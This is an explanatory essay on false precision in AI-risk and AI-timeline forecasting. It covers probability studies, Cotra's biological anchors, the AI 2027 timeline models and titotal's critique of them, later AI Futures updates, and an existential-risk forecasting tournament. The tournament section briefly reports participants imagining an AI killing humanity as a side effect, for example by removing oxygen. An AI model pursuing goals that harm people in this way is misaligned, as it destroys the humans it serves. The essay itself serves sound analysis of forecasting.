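Ruth's six probabilities multiply to exactly 10.368%, but nobody could know the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely. *False precision* means stating a result more precisely than the evidence supports. Critics often accuse modellers of it, but they can mean quite different faults.

Writing down an exact number isn't necessarily a fault. Someone can give 12% as a best guess and still expect to change it to 8% or 15% next month.

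A narrow range is a much stronger claim. If Ruth said the risk was between 10% and 11%, she would imply that no reasonable change to her inputs could move the answer outside that range. But lowering all six inputs by ten percentage points gives 3.9%, and raising them all by ten gives 23.8%.

Even a range of 4% to 24% could be too narrow, because the tree itself may have the wrong form. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the form of a model rather than the values in it. If Ruth has left out a route to catastrophe, trying other values for her six numbers won't reveal the mistake. Rounding 10.4% to "about 10%" doesn't account for a missing route either.

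### What vague words cost

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. People usually defend such language by saying that world politics is too complex for exact probabilities to mean anything. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the Bay of Pigs story to introduce a test of that defence.

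They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions in the Good Judgment Project, and rounded each one to the midpoint of its category. With three categories, for low, moderate and high confidence, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. If the extra detail was only noise, rounding should not have made the forecasts less accurate, and might even have improved them by pulling overconfident ones towards the middle. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

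| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The 562% is less dramatic than it looks, because a few questions with very small initial penalties can dominate an average of percentage changes. If a superforecaster gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0004. With two categories, the forecast becomes 25% and the penalty 0.0625, which is 156 times as large but still small. The median loss for superforecasters was 142% with two categories and 10% with seven. For everyone together, it was only 1.2% with seven, so most people could switch to seven well-defined phrases and lose very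 little accuracy.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories into which forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. For superforecasters the average was 11.3, which makes each category about nine percentage points wide. This may understate their precision, since small losses are hard to detect, but it doesn't support distinguishing 10% from 10.4%. People who were more accurate, had training or worked in teams could make finer distinctions. Education, numeracy and scores on the fox-hedgehog scale made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for accuracy.

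The losses didn't depend on easy, last-minute forecasts. Friedman and colleagues set aside near-certain forecasts from a question's final two weeks and split the rest into three groups by the time remaining, and the results were similar in each. But people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the study doesn't provide evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

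The study also has little evidence about very small probabilities. With seven equal categories, the lowest runs from 0% to 14%, so it would include both Ruth's 10.4% and an estimate of one in a million. Rounding forecasts in this category made superforecasters much less accurate. For forecasters as a whole, it slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the median log score by 7.5%, apparently because ordinary forecasters' low probabilities were often too low.

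### Do numbers create an illusion of rigour?

Everyone in the tournament gave numbers, so the rounding study can't show what happens when people think in words from the start. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) randomly assigned people to use words or numbers, with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 people from an online marketplace taking part. It was designed to test the common fear that numbers make a guess look more rigorous than it is.

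In one experiment, people read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the building, others that there was a 65% chance. If the numbers created an illusion of rigour, people who saw them should have been more willing to act and less interested in waiting for more information.

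The numbers tended to have the opposite effect. Among the 199 officials who read only about the raid, using numbers instead of words lowered average support for it from 5.3 to 4.5 and raised support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1. Support among the online participants fell by about half a point. The other 208 officials read about three operations, and numbers made no clear difference to their support.

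The choice of numbers may explain some of this caution. One version of the raid used the word "unlikely" for harm to civilians, and the other gave a 35% chance. People usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, according to an earlier review that Friedman and colleagues cite. Readers saw a scale that ranked the phrases, but anyone who took "unlikely" in its usual sense would have thought the raid safer in the verbal version. Both versions also included a warning that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information. Readers might react differently to a number without that warning, or to one from a simulation with 150 components.

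In the other experiment, using numbers made people's judgments less accurate. The 208 officials and 1,561 of the online participants judged the chances that statements were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and for online participants the difference was 11%. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for the phrases, and this overconfidence accounted for the difference in accuracy.

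The result depends partly on how the researchers converted the phrases into percentages for scoring. Using the phrases' usual meanings shrank the officials' gap from 14% to 6%. The harm was also concentrated among the least accurate people. In the more accurate half of each group, there was no significant difference between words and numbers.

Overconfidence of this kind may be easy to reduce. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

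### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of extinction from AI as an academic exercise but argue that governments shouldn't rely on them. Their objection goes far beyond unnecessary decimals and rests on five premises.

1. A government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to people who reasonably disagree.
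2. A probability can be justified by similar past cases, by a reliable theory, or by trust in the forecaster's judgment.
3. There are no suitable past cases of extinction from AI.
4. There is no reliable theory of how it would happen.
5. Nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging such risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of past cases is a matter of degree, since even a car insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that numbers are useful even when good comparisons are scarce. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February the figure was 70%, although Al Jazeera had just published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This illustrates well what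 numbers can add to conflicting news reports, but it is one success chosen after the outcome was known, and forecasters had many past invasions to compare it with.

A theory can sometimes make up for missing data. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Nobody understands AI catastrophe well enough to calculate its probability this way.

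The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies that people who manage risks often have only rough, disputed probabilities, and have to use them whenever doing nothing is also a choice. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose one. The loss of *Challenger* in 1986 was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' estimate than on the managers' figure. But Price admits that the engineers who warned against that launch had designed the part that failed, while AI researchers are warning about systems that nobody has built yet.

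The premise that nobody can check forecasters' judgment is the hardest to answer. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, a quarter of the AI experts gave AI at least a 12% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and another quarter gave it 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. For example, people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it, and forecasters graded by the log score have a reason to err upwards, since they get an infinite penalty if something happens after they gave it zero probability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to err downwards too, but set these aside.

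The Metaculus reply suggests checking people's shorter-term forecasts about AI and distrusting anyone who is constantly surprised by its progress. This would test their understanding of AI progress, but not their understanding of how to keep control of very capable systems.

The same reply also contains a mistake that shows why numbers are useful. In its example, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in 1,000. But 1% of one in 1,000 is one in 100,000, so the total risk must be at least ten times the original estimate. If the person had said only "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried", nobody could have found the inconsistency.

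### The number behind a decision

A government that ignores these estimates still has to decide what to do. Friedman and colleagues argue in the rounding study that anyone who supports a high-stakes decision must logically believe that success is likely enough to justify the cost. Suppose a safety law would cost $100 billion and halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The law is worth passing on costs and benefits alone if the risk is above 2%, because half of 2% of $10 trillion is $100 billion. A minister who rejects it on those grounds is treating the risk as lower than 2%, even if they refuse to give a number.

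The minister's decision shows only whether they put the risk above or below 2%. Ruth would support the law at 10%, and so would someone who put the risk at 3%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions and urgent research. If so, people can agree on those steps without settling whether the risk is 3% or 10%.

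The minister could also reject the law because the government can't justify it to the people it would restrict. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason, and it doesn't require a hidden estimate of the risk. But they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate.

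They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, while Price puts it on people who want to dismiss the risk, because ignoring a real threat of extinction would be far worse than worrying about a false one. A better estimate might not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what governments owe their citizens.

Another reader points out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk. With asteroids, they can use the risk if nobody acts as a baseline. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. Even if Ruth's 10.4% were exactly right, a minister would still need to know how much the law would lower it.

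Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, not to stop publishing. Ruth has done this more fully than Tomas.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who finds 10.4% too exact can give a range instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a theory that represents a person's beliefs as a committee whose members each hold exact probabilities. If the members' estimates run from 4% to 24%, the person can say the risk is below 50%, since every member agrees, but can't say whether it is above 10%.

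The main argument for such ranges is that a single number can hide how much evidence is behind it. If you have seen one coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and know nothing about another, you might give both a 50% chance of landing heads next time. With *imprecise probabilities*, you could give 50% for the first coin and a range of 0% to 100% for the second.

Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference between the coins appears when you learn something new. If you started out thinking every possible bias equally likely and the next flip landed heads, your estimate would move from 50% to 67% for the unfamiliar coin, but only to 50.5% for the familiar one. Ruth could convey the same information by saying how much she expects her estimate to change over the next year.

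Ranges are especially useful when people don't know how events are connected. If one event has an 80% chance and another 60%, the chance of both is between 40% and 60%. Multiplying them gives 48%, which is correct only if the events are independent. If Ruth had judged each of her six conditions without assuming that the earlier ones had been met, her numbers would show only that the risk was between 0% and 50%.

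It is hard to know how wide a range should be. If Ruth can't explain why one of her inputs should be 60% rather than 50%, she can use a range that includes both, but its limits may be just as arbitrary. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, which discusses Ord's single-number estimates, suggests that even after a lot of research, it may be appropriate to remain unsure of a risk's order of magnitude. For an estimate of around 10%, this uncertainty is lopsided, because the true figure could be a hundred times lower but can't be a hundred times higher.

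A range can also leave a decision open. If Ruth's range is 4% to 24%, she can support the law that is worth passing above 2%. She can't decide about a law that is worth passing only above 10% without another rule, such as preparing for the worst case or using the middle of the range, which means relying on a single number again.

Very wide ranges can also fail to narrow as evidence comes in. Suppose the committee for the unfamiliar coin includes every possible opinion, however stubborn. After a thousand heads in a row, some members will still expect tails, so the range will stay as wide as it was. Lyon (2017) discusses this objection, known as the inductive learning problem.

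### When the argument itself may be wrong

A range based on Ruth's tree still assumes that the tree is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the chance that an argument about risk contains a serious flaw. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1%. The total is

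0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

That is about one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for the risk given a flaw as well, which gives about one in a million. The same reasoning appeared in the talk about the Large Hadron Collider that Yudkowsky criticised.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in everyday use.

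A numerical estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A nuclear bomb tested in 1954 exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers' model left out an important reaction. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity helps keep the planet warm. His range was wide, but the true age, about 4.5 billion years, was far outside it.

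Experts can miss such flaws even when the stakes are high. An analysis of an earlier particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the annual risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a real flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at below one in a trillion.

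Even so, some estimates are too low for anyone to justify. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the physicist's reasoning must be far higher.

Ord and colleagues' correction matters most for very low estimates like these. Thorstad's probabilities for Carlsmith's premises gave a risk of one in five million. If there were a 1% chance that his reasoning was badly wrong, and a 5% risk in that case, the total would be about one in 2,000. But he may have already allowed for being wrong when he chose his numbers.

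A 10% estimate would hardly change if the chance of a flaw were one in 1,000, but the chance that Ruth's tree has the wrong form is surely much higher. Suppose she puts it at 50%. Her overall estimate falls to 6.2% if she thinks the risk would be 2% in that case, and rises to 20.2% if she thinks it would be 30%. She can't get the chance that the form is wrong, or the risk if it is, from the tree itself. She has to judge both tacitly, and they affect her answer as much as anything in the tree.

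Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments so that a mistake in one matters less. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider combined three, so there were still other reasons to think black holes harmless if they didn't evaporate as expected. A second tree from Ruth would probably share the first one's mistakes.

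## Models of when advanced AI will arrive

AI *timelines*, which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, depend on things that researchers can measure a few years later, such as the price of computing power. This makes them easier to examine than the step in Ruth's tree at which humans lose control, which nobody can check. The best-known timeline models have already needed large corrections, so we can see how they went wrong and how their builders responded.

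### From brains to a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 169-page report on when someone would build *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's model estimates when somebody could afford the computation needed to train such a system.

1. It starts with how much computation the training would take using the methods of 2020. Cotra weighted several estimates from nature, the *biological anchors*. The central ones ask what a system with the computing power of a human brain would need to learn its tasks. The largest counts all the computation that animal brains did during evolution.
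2. It lowers this requirement each year because researchers find more efficient ways to train AI, which is known as *algorithmic progress*.
3. It makes computation cheaper each year as chips improve.
4. It raises the amount that companies are willing to spend.

The report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the report.

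The median now looks much too late, mostly because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 review by John Crox to compare the model's inputs with what happened. Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to predict that the computation effectively available would grow 3.6-fold each year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

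A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. If transformative AI needs a trillion times more effective computation than anyone had in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would supply it in about 22 years, in 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would supply it in about 12 years, in 2032. Crox found a similar shift when he put the measured figures into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model: the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030.

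Cotra had warned readers about this input: "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was an image recognition paper, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because she judged that narrow tests probably overstated it, and she expected many readers to disagree. So part of the error came from a tacit judgment inside an explicit model, where anyone could see it. The blogger Nostalgebraist identified the same weak input at the time. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision, pointed to newer data in which efficiency doubled every year, not every 2.5 years.

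Despite the warning, the forecast was still too certain. Cotra's model used a single number for the rate instead of a range, and it gave less than a 10% chance of advanced AI arriving as early as today's typical forecast.

Cotra recalls that the model's output roughly matched her overall view in 2020, though her probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" from day to day. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median to about 2040. Her reasons were that less capable systems might be enough to transform the world, that training on short tasks might be enough to produce them, and that progress had been surprisingly fast.

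### Do the anchors bear on the question?

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with an imaginary argument with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. Yudkowsky objected that brains and computers use their resources so differently that we can infer very little about the needs of one from the needs of the other. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when AI would arrive by asking when computers could draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late, because he expected someone to find a better method of building AI before the computation for the current one became affordable.

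Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report to set a bound, not to pinpoint a date. It gave him a reason to doubt that transformative AI would take much longer than the anchors implied, and he accepted that it could come sooner. Yudkowsky had already questioned this use too in his essay, arguing that engineers who don't understand how to build a mind might need far more computation than evolution's design does, in which case the anchors wouldn't give an upper bound either.

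Progress since 2020 has mostly come from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, with no change of method as large as the one Yudkowsky had in mind. The choice of anchors also mattered less than critics expected. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model's estimates barely change if you keep only the most plausible anchor. But Yudkowsky, who published no model, seems to have been right that Cotra's dates were too late. Cotra's model described how progress would happen better than it predicted when, though both verdicts rest on what people now expect, since nobody has yet built the kind of AI that the report was about.

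### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. An accompanying model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and at a thirtieth of the cost. Two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, supplied most of the model's numbers.

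The simpler version of the model relies on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. An 80% time horizon of one hour means the AI succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person an hour. The model has five steps.

1. Start with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025.
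2. Choose a growth curve. Each forecaster gave roughly a 40% chance that the horizon would keep doubling every 4.5 months, and roughly another 40% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.
3. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years.
4. Add a few months for the system to become fast and cheap enough.
5. Bring the date forward, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

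A computer repeats these steps many times with different values to produce a range of dates.

The team's preferred version starts later, when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The horizon then grows to a lower threshold, and the model adds time for *gaps* between doing well on tests and doing the real job, such as handling much larger software projects. With the forecasters' central estimates, the growth stage takes about 18 months and the other stages add 24.5 months. The estimates for the gaps were direct guesses about technology that didn't exist yet.

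### A curve that ignores its starting point

The computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, found a strange property in the curve with shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

The total never exceeds T/α, however large n gets. With T = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, this limit is 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within that time, whatever AI can do at the start.

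The starting point matters little on this curve. By the forecasters' numbers, growing from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 months of work takes about 10 doublings, or 29 months. Starting from 15 *nanoseconds*, which is 60 billion times shorter, would take about 46 doublings but only 45 months. When a Reddit user tried this starting point in the published code, the median moved to 2035, because many of the runs used other curves, on which the extra doublings take years. But the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, so the starting data hardly affected the runs that made 2027 look likely.

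Past data can't easily settle which curve is right. Suppose testers measure an AI time horizon every six months and get 1, 1.9, 3.7, 7.6 and 16 minutes, with the last measurement on 1 January 2025. A curve that doubles every six months predicts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A curve whose first doubling takes about seven months, with each later one 10% shorter, predicts 1, 1.8, 3.5, 7.1 and 16. Both are within 10% of every measurement, but they lead to very different dates:

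| Time horizon | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | August 2029 | May 2027 |
| One year of work | June 2031 | November 2027 |
| Ten years of work | February 2033 | February 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | October 2028 |

The numbers are invented, but titotal had the same problem with METR's 11 data points. Two curves fitted them almost equally well, and both allowed progress to accelerate. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. METR's simpler trend, which has a constant doubling time, reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days and put month-long tasks about four years away.

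Errors in the measurements matter less than the choice of curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, which would shift every date in the constant-doubling column above by about seven months.

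### What an outsider found

Because the team had published their code, titotal could also look for mistakes in how the model worked. Several of the mistakes titotal found were unrelated to whether the forecasters were too optimistic about AI.

- Running step 5 backwards implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.
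- The curve labelled "exponential" also accelerated, because step 5 applied to it too.
- The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it. The forecasters had entered their own dates, which were quite different.
- A graph that members of the team shared as the scenario's prediction didn't come from the model.
- One argument for accelerating growth was that companies now release their models sooner after training them. If so, the underlying progress is slower than release dates suggest, which points the other way.

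Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments on titotal's post. They agreed to correct the graph, drop the argument about release dates and explain the RE-Bench dates, and they paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and defended modelling important factors that nobody had data on. Lifland also strongly favoured adjusting a model's inputs by intuition. Both considered their timelines model the "least bad" one and challenged critics to build a better one.

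*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That is a reasonable objection for a period when growth might be changing, but it does little to support the shrinking-doubling curve, because the AI 2027 team offered little evidence for that curve over others that also accelerate.

Nobody could have found these errors in a bare statement that superhuman coders would probably arrive around 2027, but publishing the model didn't make them easy to find. The team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario, though some saw only parts of it. *The practical value of flawed models* describes finding the accelerating curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero in the code, yet not noticing how strange it was. titotal spent a lot of spare time on the critique,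 and at first mistakenly accused the team of leaving out an input that was in one of their tables.

The published model may also have made the date more persuasive than it should have been. The simulation used the forecasters' own dates, but a casual reader would have assumed that the RE-Bench curve helped produce the forecast.

### The AI Futures Model and the scenario's grades

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before full automation, the part of the old model that had failed titotal's backwards test. The new milestone was the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it for coding.

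By August 2026 the team wanted to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, and that disagreement about the shape of the curve can lead to "vastly different predictions". This is close to titotal's main complaint. The team added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

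The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. So uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. If current uplift is instead 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, it takes 8.9 doublings and the date is spring 2030.

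The team also graded the scenario itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. In August 2026 the team put the pace at 70% to 90%, but they had removed some older predictions from the comparison, so some of the rise may not reflect faster progress. They judged the section on coding in early 2026 very accurate, but China's government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario predicted.

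The forecasters gave themselves these grades, and a different measure can give a much worse one. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario's curve with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. At 80% success, the scenario's time horizons were more than 100 times longer than those inside either company. This suggests that a month-long time horizon on tests may be a poor sign that AI can replace a researcher. It doesn't show that the curve was off by that much on METR's tests, which use tidier tasks than real work.

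### Did beliefs follow the model?

The dates in *AI 2027* didn't come from the published model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that they were similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing, and that this median had moved later by the time they published. In reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo said that one purpose of the model was to "justify the timelines in AI 2027, given limited time."

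Still, the models did change Lifland's mind. He has said that early versions gave earlier dates than he had expected, which made him expect human-level AI sooner. His median was 2031 when *AI 2027* came out. It moved to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, and to 2035 that November after early results from its replacement. But he never simply adopted the output, and when the old model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, he said 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

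Judgment also shaped the inputs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new AI system had impressed him, so he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That may have been sensible, but it means the model's earlier date partly reflects his judgment.

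In August, Kokotajlo found it striking that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so his expectations could have influenced all the results, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the team may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their numbers. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, though Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

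### The November 2026 update

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

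They all now expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. If the new forecast is right, the old model's forecast of a superhuman coder in December 2028 was closer than Lifland's more cautious forecast of 2030, though in August Lifland had thought 2030 looked better. The team tried to work out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

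They still used the model, however, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. The median among those was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model has the right form and only its inputs were wrong. But even in the most aggressive version, fewer than 4% of runs matched the new estimate. If the model failed because it left something out, those runs may have matched for the wrong reasons.

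The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. People who expect AI to take longer to surpass experts in other fields often think this depends on data from those fields, which faster AI research may not supply. The model treats surpassing those experts as another milestone in AI research, so fitting the model to METR's estimate can't test whether they are right.

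METR's estimate is partly a tacit judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Readers can rerun the AI Futures Model with other inputs, but must rely on METR's judgment for the input that changed the team's forecast most.

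## How forecasts about AI progress have scored

Many narrow forecasts about AI can already be scored, such as how well it would do on a particular mathematics test, but forecasts of when AI will transform the world can't be scored yet. Most published results compare one group of people with another, though a few compare people with a formula, which is closer to the difference between Ruth and Tomas.

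### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament on threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on questions about years after 2030 they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

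The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Institute. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, so some participants pointed out that about 10,000 people live in uncontacted tribes and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. Others thought it might kill everyone as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding.

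Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because nobody would prove them wrong soon.

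Both groups gave numbers and wrote out their reasons, so the gap between 0.38% and 3% isn't a difference between explicit and tacit reasoning. It may partly reflect who signed up. According to the full report, as quoted by readers discussing the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

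People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median estimate of 0.24%, but that was only five people. Superforecasters did better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may come from familiarity rather than insight.

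### What had come true by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Each group had given these probabilities to the AI achievements that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
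| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
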